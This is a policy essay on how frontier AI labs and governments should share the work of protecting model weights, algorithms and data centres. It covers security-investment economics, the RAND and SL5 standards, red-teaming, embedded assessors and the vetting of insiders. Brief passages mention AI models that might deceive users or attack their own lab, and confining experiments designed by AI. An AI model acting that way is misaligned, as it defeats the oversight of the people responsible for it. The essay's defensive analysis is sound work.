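Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, argued that governments have the best attackers and technology companies have the best defenders. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Professional testers cannot lawfully use some of a foreign intelligence service's methods, such as planting a spy on the staff or corrupting a supplier's software. A government team can imitate a top state attacker more closely, but it needs the lab's cooperation and will not want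 to reveal its tools to people without a clearance. The lab and the state should therefore share responsibility for testing defences against the strongest attackers. The lab remains responsible for testing against ordinary criminals and can hire a security company to do it.

### Why a careful company still spends too little

The spending question takes more work than the others, because a company will usually spend something on a function and we have to judge whether that is enough. The standard model comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002).

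In the model, a company has information to protect. If it spends nothing more on security, an attack will succeed with probability *v*. *L* is the company's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anybody attacks. Spending *z* lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*, and each dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company avoids (*v* − *S*) × *L* in expected losses and pays *z*, so it should stop spending when the next dollar would avoid exactly one dollar of expected loss.

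That point comes surprisingly early. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of *vL*, which is the loss the company would expect if it did nothing. One of the simplest curves is

*S* = *v* / (*az* + 1)

where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. Setting the benefit of the next dollar equal to its cost gives the best spending as

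*z* = (√(*vaL*) − 1) / *a*

With this curve the best spending never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss.

*L* covers only the company's own loss. If a spy steals an AI model and uses it for cyberattacks, the lab may lose sales, but strangers lose much more. Economists call the strangers' losses external, and a company that considers only its own accounts ignores them. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes how Gordon and others later extended the economic model to include them. The same reasoning gives the best level of spending for society when *L* includes everyone's losses.

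As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing a lab's weights (*v* = 0.5), and *a* is 0.01 per $1 million spent, so the first $100 million halves the risk. The theft would cost the lab $4 billion and society, including the lab, $40 billion.

| | Counting only the lab's loss | Counting everybody's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $4 billion | $40 billion |
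| Expected loss with no extra spending | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Best spending | $347 million | $1,314 million |
| Remaining chance of theft | 11% | 3.5% |
| Spending as a share of expected loss | 17% | 6.6% |

The lab underspends because going beyond $347 million would lose it money, not because it is careless or short-sighted. At that point, one more dollar would save the lab just under a dollar and society nearly ten. Raising spending to $1,314 million would cost another $967 million but reduce the lab's own expected loss by only about $306 million. Shareholders would lose about $660 million on net, while society's expected loss would fall by about $3.1 billion.

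Competition makes this worse. Ladish guessed that security against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he called the estimate rough. A company that paid for it would fall behind rivals that did not.

The exact figures are not very reliable because they depend on the assumed curve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves on which the best spending approaches 50 percent of the expected loss and, after relaxing one technical condition, others on which it approaches 100 percent. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that any real system follows the original curves. The 37 percent figure is therefore not a sound rule for setting a lab's security budget.

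The model fails more seriously if protection only works above a threshold. Gordon and Loeb assume that even a small investment reduces risk a little, and they acknowledge that a company will invest nothing if the fixed cost is large enough. Against a top state's hackers, half of an isolated data centre may give no more protection than none. Suppose that the lab's risk stays at 50 percent until it has spent $2 billion and then drops to 5 percent. The lab would spend nothing, because the $2 billion would reduce its expected loss by only $1.8 billion, although the project would reduce society's expected loss by $18 billion. A government grant of $100 million would not change the lab's decision, but one of slightly more than $200 million would.

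Gordon and Loeb also said they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. A company or country facing ruin will reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, which suggests spending more than the model recommends. The chance of an attack is also hard to estimate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and victims of state attacks often keep quiet or never find out.

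The model also simplifies by holding the chance of an attack fixed. That is roughly true for a single company, but a government can lower the chance by making attackers expect punishment, which a lab can't quite do however much it spends on its own security.

The direction of the gap is much more certain than its size. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for every curve that meets their basic assumptions, the best level of spending rises with the loss, so a company that counts only part of the loss will spend too little. The shortfall varies by security function because a lab has stronger reasons of its own to protect a training method that would help a competitor than to look for customers who are planning to hurt somebody else.

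Company commitments fit this pattern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. Ladish, like Gekker and colleagues, doubted that commercial incentives alone would get labs to the highest security level.

### One decision-maker for each shared function

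When responsibility is divided sharply, attackers can look for the places where one party's duties stop. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter. The project involved many companies, and the hackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used that access to reach others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar worry when it declined to draw a clear line between a plant's responsibility and the government's.

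That is a good reason for the parties to overlap in their work, but not in their authority. Suppose a lab and the FBI both notice a foreign intruder in the machines where a model is training. The lab wants to disconnect the machines immediately. The FBI wants to watch for another day to learn who the intruder is, but the intruder could steal the model's weights in that time. If neither has final authority, they may argue for hours, or each may assume the other is dealing with it. They can share records, analysts and equipment, provided everyone knows beforehand which person decides when to disconnect. Since the decision is urgent and the machines belong to the lab or its cloud provider, that person should normally work for the lab and have a duty to call the FBI at once.

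Gekker and colleagues want partnerships between labs and government to define who decides on standards, funding and daily operations, with independent audits to stop either side from dominating. Egan and colleagues proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, but the White House gave the leading role to the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its chair, Jay Clayton, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the industry's voluntary accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the system through which labs warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems.

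A named official is therefore in charge of incident reporting, which is an improvement. What happens after a report comes in is less clear. The task force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. A lab that wants to comply still has to work out which responsibilities are its own. The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

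A written division can also cover jobs that its drafters did not foresee. The sensible default is for the lab to own any unlisted job until an agency accepts it in writing, because the lab is already on site and can usually start without new legal authority. The lab cannot do work that requires state powers, so the government also has to name an official for the lab to call when such work comes up.

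## Protecting models, algorithms and data centres, and checking that the protection works

A lab has to do most of the work of protecting its weights and code, because it controls the systems that hold them. How well it can protect them without the government's help depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND listed the measures a lab would probably need at each of its five security levels, and Gekker and colleagues estimated in July 2026 how long labs would take to reach the top three.

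| Level | Main additions | Independent layers of defence | Estimated time to reach it | Can a lab do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Fewer people with access, software that prevents copying, a programme against insider threats | Two | About one year, with private money | Yes |
| SL4 | Encryption while the weights are in use, isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | Four | Two to three years, with private money | Mostly, but it depends on chip makers and cloud providers |
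| SL5 | Networks cut off from the outside world, secure sites, very few trusted suppliers | Eight | At least five years, with help from national security agencies | No |

### What a lab can do with its own money

At SL3 a lab has to assume that the attacker already has some access, as a disgruntled employee does, or knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found. The best response is to leave very few ways of reaching the weights. The lab keeps the weights in a few closely watched places. Staff run or test the model through software that doesn't let them copy the weights, and a second person has to approve the most sensitive operations. Outside experts who have seen the design and the code then try to break in.

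All of this takes money and discipline but no state power. The hardest question is how many people should have access to the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. The question matters less if software lets researchers query a model without being able to copy it, because those researchers are much less dangerous and the lab has less reason to deny them access.

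SL4 is meant to stop state hacking groups that keep stocks of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND therefore advises labs to enforce security rules in hardware rather than software at the most critical points.

One such rule limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in under half an hour over an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits per second. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, the theft would take about six months.

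RAND's experts argued heatedly over this limit on outgoing data, perhaps because its value depends on how heavily a model is used. A busy service that sends its customers a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, needs about 32 megabits per second. A thief who took over that whole allowance could copy out the weights in six days. So for a popular model, the limit mainly gives the lab time to notice the theft. It works much better for a model that only the lab's own researchers use.

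Confidential computing was much less controversial. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or crossing a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. With confidential computing, the chip keeps the decrypted weights in a sealed area that neither the rest of the computer nor an administrator can read. The chip also produces a cryptographic proof of which code it is running, and the lab can withhold the decryption key until it has checked that proof.

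Confidential computing was not ready for production when RAND wrote about it in 2024. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues described joint projects by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic, to use it when running models for customers. It still has gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to keep their memory isolated, and that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. These designs therefore do not protect against a cloud provider's technician who has physical access to the server.

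A lab cannot close such gaps by itself, because the chip designer has to build in the protection years before the chip goes on sale. The lab therefore depends on its suppliers, but not on the government. The other SL4 measures mostly depend on whether the lab is willing to adopt them. RAND wants the lab to vet its investors, occasionally test the integrity of its employees, hire people who have dealt with foreign intelligence agencies, and let the security team refuse compromises that other departments want.

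### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and thought that no off-the-shelf product or ordinary industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn SL5 into something labs could build. Its technical group has about a hundred members, including security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. Version 0.1 of its standard is dated March 2026.

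The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls leave details for the user to fill in. One requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation decide which actions. Thiergart and colleagues apply this control to operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them, and require at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

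An overlay saves labs and their customers from learning a new system. It also keeps the additions separate from the NIST text, so readers can easily see what is new. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The authors plan to add the rest, starting from the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data.

Protection starts with training and studying models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The network can span several sites, but data sent between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a hidden flaw in one does not expose the data.

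The weights are in weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated zones within that network. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. It runs only code that the lab has tested and signed in advance, so nobody can write a new program inside it. A physical limit caps how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on an encrypted drive. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines.

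The buildings follow the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and wireless devices are banned. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a well-equipped attacker can use to reconstruct what a machine is doing. At least two of the most trusted employees must be present at all times and must escort everyone else.

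The lab also has to inspect incoming training data, because it can carry an attack. All outside data stays in a separate area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They require labs to pay for research on the problem, which may not have a solution.

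A private company could build much of this from published rules, but according to Gekker and colleagues it would still lack secure sites with classified protections and counterintelligence, meaning help in spotting and answering a foreign state's attempt to infiltrate the lab. The Task Force says it is unsure whether private vetting of staff can ever be enough. The approval process is also weak. An official has to certify that a room holding government secrets meets the rules, but the draft has the lab's own security chief certify the lab's building, at the level where mistakes matter most.

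The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance line can be secure enough to carry data between a lab's data centres, and it asks for evidence. A lab may want to spread the training of one model over several data centres, which then have to exchange huge amounts of data constantly. If they can do so only on encrypted drives, such training may be impossible or may need quite different methods.

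### How long SL5 would take, and what it would cost

The published timetables for SL5 look contradictory. Gekker and colleagues' minimum of five years would put SL5 in 2031 at the earliest. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In August 2026 RAND published a design for SL5 data centres that it said could be built "today with proven technologies".

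Much of the disagreement arises because the groups mean different things. The August design is for inference (running a finished model), so it can rely on devices that let data flow in only one direction, and it needs no researchers rewriting code beside the weights. RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response, where buyers will accept inconvenience that a company's ordinary customers would not. "Today" refers to the technology, and construction and accreditation would still take time.

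The Task Force is setting a target. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that without a push, SL5 will probably arrive too late, after AI systems have begun to automate AI research. The institute is a non-profit whose chief executive co-leads the effort. The five-year estimate for a whole lab therefore seems the safest for planning, though a secure site for running a few finished models could come sooner.

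*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes that the White House lead a national effort over two to three years. Its author, Sella Nevo, also led RAND's 2024 study. The effort would start with a study of whether existing government or commercial sites could be adapted. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would then pay for small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found to be dangerous only after its training was complete.

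Full-scale data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The same programme would pay for research into safer chips and software, map the supply chain, and help the labs use technology for making hardware tamper-resistant, some of which the government has so far not shared.

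Nevo wants to create the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it yet. The proposal is easier to accept because it doesn't slow any lab down, but tens of billions is a lot to spend on an option. The spending is most worthwhile if the secure sites are also used steadily, for example to run models for the government, in the years before a lab needs them for its own research.

The one-, three- and five-year estimates are expert judgement, and Gekker and colleagues show no calculation for them. They did use a formal method to rank the field's priorities. They interviewed five of the thirty experts they had invited, then listed 60 possible projects. Fourteen people at a workshop added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, then averaged them.

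A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first with 46.9, just ahead of government intelligence-sharing with labs at 46.8. Public-private investment in security came sixth with 38.5. On this scale, a project's average would rise by more than six points if one of the fourteen participants changed a 4 to a 5. The exact order therefore means little, but many of the top projects need the government.

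A separate ranking measured cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Seven more experts judged the effort required, and the researchers counted existing projects from public sources. The formula gives higher scores to work that takes little effort and that few existing projects address. A public library of security resources ranked first even though its importance score was only 8.75.

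The authors' business interests are relevant to some of these results. Staff of the security-testing company Irregular helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two of the projects that scored well for cost-effectiveness, better audits and specifications for elite attack simulations, are close to what Irregular sells. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, whose tools monitor AI agents. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for signs of bias. These interests seem less likely to have biased the time estimates than the rankings.

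### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Limiting outgoing data does not protect algorithmic insights. Under a limit of one megabit per second, a two-terabyte model would take six months to send out, but a page describing a new training method would take a fraction of a second. A person could also remember the method.

Nobody needs to carry model weights around, so even at SL2 a lab can keep them only on servers and off laptops, which removes a whole class of attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a lab could ever isolate its algorithmic insights so completely. They also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

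The twenty experts consulted worried most about human sources, such as a recruited employee or a researcher who says too much at a conference. They judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including tricking staff, exploiting former employees and using exposed passwords. These attacks succeed because defenders are careless, so better technology helps only a little.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the research so that few people know more than their own part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how it becomes stricter at each security level (SL). At SL2, teams share sensitive work informally with those who need it. At SL3, the lab draws up formal compartments, with lists of authorised people and controls on who can open each file. At SL4, each compartment has its own encryption, so that a planted spy could reach only one area. At SL5, nobody may belong to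 more than one of the most sensitive compartments. All the work takes place at approved sites, and the lab restricts researchers' travel and may house them on site.

Dividing research secrets into compartments harms research more than protecting weights does, because good ideas often come from combining results from different teams. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may also reveal one team's secrets to another, and at SL4 the lab has to give up any assistant that does not run on its own machines. A lab where AI writes much of the code would need to run a separate assistant inside each compartment or accept slower work.

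Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that a company can reach SL3 for insights while still looking like a normal company, since careful defence contractors already work in a similar way. Beyond that, it might need government help with vetting and secure buildings. A company doesn't have to protect every insight so heavily. Rivals will discover some within weeks, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest compartments for the few that would still be valuable in a year or two.

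### How secure the labs are now

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said that the labs do not publicly state their security levels. Thiergart, who had worked with them, estimated that most were completing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, and that a few were much worse. This estimate is informal, but it fits the later evidence. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues gave labs another year to reach SL3, which they would hardly have done if most labs had already reached it.

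The companies' statements are consistent with this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than a hundred security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and early limits on outgoing data. It said these mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers, roughly the threat SL3 is meant to address.

Other labs had promised less. Nevo's 2025 review found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These promises are weak evidence of how well the labs protect their models, since a lab may do more or less than it promised.

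*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that the data centres now under construction are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. Shortages of power and permits will push many of them outside the West, where the institute thinks they will be especially exposed. Security features are cheaper to install during construction, and some are impossible to add afterwards, so the decisions companies make in 2026 will limit how secure their data centres can be in 2031.

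Nobody can check a lab's claims properly without an agreed standard, and several are being developed. NIST published the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, NIST divides responsibility among the data-centre operator, the tenants and the model's owner, but gives most attention to the operator. A lab that rents its computers would still need a contract specifying which company watches for intruders. At a workshop that month, NIST (2026) heard about the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3, and a data-centre framework from CAISI.

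The older standards leave gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains that monitoring methods designed for office networks may not cope with the volume of data inside an AI data centre. It also finds that the standards rarely require enough protection against stray radio signals unless the site handles classified work. A company can therefore pass a reputable audit and still be vulnerable to the attackers that matter most to a frontier lab.

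### Testing a lab by attacking it

An audit can confirm that a lab has a control in place, but not whether it works. The usual way to test that is red-teaming, in which friendly hackers try to break in. As with the mock assaults on nuclear plants, the value of red-teaming depends on how closely the testers resemble real attackers.

Gekker and colleagues think that companies can already hire teams that imitate a crime syndicate well and, at a high price, some routine state operations. No commercial service can fully imitate a top state on one of its priority missions, because a private team cannot afford a billion-dollar operation, has no stockpile of unknown software flaws, and does not know which methods foreign intelligence services now prefer.

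Nevo therefore wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to carry out test attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and deception of staff. The lab would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. These exercises would need careful legal drafting, since American law gives the CIA no internal security role, and each exercise would require the lab's consent or a statute. The agencies could usually keep their tools secret, since a lab needs to know which weakness they exploited but not how they exploited it.

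Even the NSA is unlikely to spend years and a billion dollars on a security test, so state testers, like private ones, will have to take short cuts. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the lab give the testers an employee's password, a foothold inside the network or a full description of the system, on the assumption that a patient state attacker would eventually get these. The testers then check whether the remaining defences hold.

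Private testers cannot show how likely a foreign service is to gain its first foothold, but they can show what happens after that. This gives them a larger role than their limits might suggest. The state's particular contribution is to choose realistic starting points for the tests and to use methods that the law denies to private testers.

The lab must also act on the results. Gekker and colleagues propose deadlines, for example two weeks to fix an urgent weakness and four for a serious one, followed by a second attack to check the repair. They also want the testers' pay to reward finding problems. A lab that chooses and pays its own testers has an interest in a gentle test, so somebody outside the lab ought to approve the team and the rules.

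The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, launched in 2014, offers a useful way to combine commercial testers with government knowledge. An accredited company first studies who is likely to attack a particular bank and how. It then uses this research to write realistic scenarios, which can draw on government information as well as commercial research. Accredited testers carry out the attacks on the bank's live systems, and only a handful of the bank's staff know about the exercise. The regulator sees the results, and the bank agrees on a plan to fix the weaknesses.

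CBEST divides the work sensibly. The bank pays, private experts do the hacking, and the public authority makes sure that the test resembles a real threat and that the bank acts on the results. A version for frontier labs could start by testing defences against attackers at SL3 and SL4, whom private teams can imitate, and bring in state testers only for the hardest cases. It would need a public body with as much authority over the companies it tests as the Bank of England has over banks, and CAISI does not have that authority.

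### Assessors inside the company

A red-team exercise lasts weeks or months, while a lab's systems change constantly. In autumn 2026 two labs began to give outside assessors ongoing access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

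People with that kind of access can see things that no published report would contain. They can compare a written policy with what engineers do, notice that staff routinely work around a control, and ask why. Private assessors can also hire specialists at market salaries, which a government office struggles to do.

These arrangements are not security audits, however. The four organisations are known mainly for studying what models can do, whether they deceive their users, and how they work internally. That work helps judge whether an AI system might attack its own lab. It is much less useful for finding out whether a foreign service has tampered with a supplier's chips or recruited a system administrator, and neither announcement provides for giving the assessors classified information about such attackers.

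Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, and Gekker and colleagues cite the similar inspectors who work full-time at nuclear reactors. METR has comparable access but less power. Bank examiners have a right to enter, and their regulator can order changes. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and its main sanction is publicity, which works badly for security flaws because publishing them helps attackers. An embedded assessor who finds a serious flaw therefore needs to be able to report it to an official with a security clearance and the authority to insist on a repair.

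### Whether it can work, and what it does to research

Some experts doubt that any of these measures would stop a top state. RAND's interviewees disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an operation that a leading power had made a priority. Such powers have reached air-gapped networks before by getting people or infected devices across the gap.

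Trying to keep such an attacker out is still worthwhile, even though the doubters are probably right that no lab can promise to do so for ever. The most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations at once, so a lab that forces its attacker to use one leaves it with fewer for other targets. Thiergart made a similar argument in 2025, that defenders can make an attack require far more resources even if perfect security is impossible. Delaying an attacker also helps when a model loses value quickly. A state that needs three years to steal a model may by then have built a better one itself.

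The doubt is strongest for models that serve millions of customers. Such a model has to be connected to the internet in some way, and even if its weights are perfectly guarded, a rival can copy some of its abilities by training a new model on its answers. RAND's design for secure inference centres reduces the problem by restricting what flows in and out, but it suits a model built for government use better than a mass-market chatbot.

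A lab that uses its best model mainly for its own research is in a better position, because it can disconnect the model without losing all the income from it and can go on selling access to older ones. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard chiefly for a lab like this, one close to automating AI research, where most of a model's value comes from its work inside the company.

The objection that strong security slows research is harder to answer. In RAND's interviews, the most controversial measures were those that hurt productivity and collaboration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that people who wanted strong security accepted that it was expensive, and people who stressed the expense accepted that the threat was real. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether a particular lab's secrets were worth it. Thiergart, who wants SL5, still thinks that copying the government's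 extreme compartmentalisation would burden the industry too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote secure site.

The draft standard tries to limit the burden on researchers by confining its strictest controls to the smallest possible space. Researchers can experiment fairly freely on the wider isolated network and face those controls only when they need the weights. Some of the network can be reached from offices in cities such as San Francisco, but each office would still have to meet the building rules, and staff would lose ordinary internet access on their research machines. No lab has published results from working this way, so the effect on research speed is unknown. A trial with one team would be an inexpensive way to measure it.

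The other reply is that labs can prepare now and take on the full burden only when a model is important enough. This is the strongest practical argument for the Task Force's approach, but it works only if labs switch in time. Isolation does not protect weights that a spy has already copied, and six months is a long time to run an exposed system after deciding that it needs protection. The draft also lets each lab choose the capability level at which SL5 rules apply. A lab that counts only its own losses will set that threshold too high. If the government pays for secure sites, it should have a say in when labs must move into them.

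## Vetting the people who have access

Even with every defence in the draft SL5 standard in place, some people will have access to the weights, and many more will know how the lab trains its models. The standard relies on vetting to choose those people, and a lab can do only part of that vetting itself.

### What insiders have done

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the 2024 indictment, he copied confidential files for about a year from May 2022, pasting the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Prosecutors said that during this time he was also discussing a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founding another. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Gekker and colleagues say he took thousands of pages, including chip designs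 and software for training advanced AI.

A check before hiring would probably have found nothing, because Ding's thefts began three years after he joined Google. Monitoring had a better chance of catching him. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. Comparing door records with travel records might have exposed this.

North Korean workers have obtained American IT jobs by using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Some rely on "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the employer's computers running so that the logins look local. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired such a worker after four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the stolen identity belonged to a real American. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing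 that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

A vetting plan has to include visitors, cleaners and contractors as well as employees. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and somebody with physical access must have put it there. Some staff had raised concerns about the company's security even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

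These cases don't show how common insider spying is, because they include only people who were caught. The NSA says that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' models, research and people (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It had a reason to stress the threat, since it was defending itself against reports that it was slowing the industry down, but it also has better evidence than anyone else.

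### What an employer can do alone

A standard commercial background check covers criminal records and past employment. It catches people who use their own names but lie about their careers. It doesn't show whether someone has debts that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, or meets regularly with its officers.

The labs have been hiring people who know how spies recruit. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 employees for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, against 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other staff cannot enter. The new hires can train colleagues, question odd behaviour and design better controls, but they can't bring the classified files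 they used in their old jobs.

Employment law also limits how a company can act on its suspicions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to reject someone because of national origin. A lab can ask every applicant for a sensitive post about contacts with foreign officials, but it can't ask only those born in China. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas, whom Title VII still protects from discrimination by national origin.

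Both statutes have exceptions for security rules that come from the state. Under Title VII, an employer may turn away someone who fails a security requirement imposed under a statute or presidential order. The immigration law permits a citizenship rule where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires one. So a lab would generally be breaking the law if it decided by itself to hire only citizens, but it could lawfully do so if a Pentagon contract required it.

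The federal government also has more freedom than private companies to use lie detectors. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. A company investigating a particular loss, such as one from industrial espionage, may ask an employee whom it reasonably suspects to take one, but it cannot punish anyone on the result alone. The federal government may test the staff of certain defence, nuclear and intelligence contractors. Labs lose little from this restriction, because a 2003 review by the US National Academies concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

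California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, adds another obstacle. State law requires employers who pay an outside firm to investigate a candidate to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence altogether, because no investigator wants to give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

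Export law, by contrast, sometimes requires a lab to treat staff differently by nationality, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

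### How a company and its staff get clearances

A government investigation covers the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, work history and social media. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, gives fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test. Lying on the form is a crime, whereas someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only losing the job. Investigators also interview people who know the applicant and search government records that no company can see.

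Before a company can get security clearances for its staff, it needs a facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for one, on the basis of a contract that requires access to classified information. A lab that sells to the Pentagon can easily find a sponsor, but there is no obvious sponsor for a lab that declines such work.

The DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees cleared companies, then examines who owns and influences the firm. The company declares its foreign shareholders, lenders, income and directors. Frontier labs have a lot to declare because they have raised money around the world. The Japanese group SoftBank, for instance, is one of OpenAI's largest investors. A company with foreign investors can still get a clearance. If the foreign stake is small and passive, a board resolution barring the investor from classified work may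 be enough. A foreign owner with control may have to hand the running of the business to cleared American citizens.

The company must also appoint a facility security officer, who manages its clearances and reports problems, and a senior official responsible for insider threats. Both of them and the top manager need clearances. Until they are cleared, the company cannot put forward for clearance other staff whose jobs require classified information.

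The process for each of them has three stages. The company and the applicant submit the paperwork, investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides whether the person is eligible, using published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published the average waiting times for defence contractors' staff in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June.

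| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The wait for a decision is now longer than the investigation. These averages are longer than the 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret that ClearanceJobs (2026) gave for the first quarter, but the earlier figures left out the slowest tenth of cases, so comparing them doesn't show how much the service has deteriorated. The data is also unreliable. In December 2025 GAO found that 86 percent of agencies' figures on vetting times were inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20 percent, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers on a recruitment blog.

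Not everyone has to wait the full eight months. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* estimates that about 80 percent of people going through government vetting start work on a preliminary decision, after checks of their forms, their fingerprints and a few of the most revealing records. Only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. A preliminary decision is a poor safeguard against a trained spy, whose forms will show nothing suspicious.

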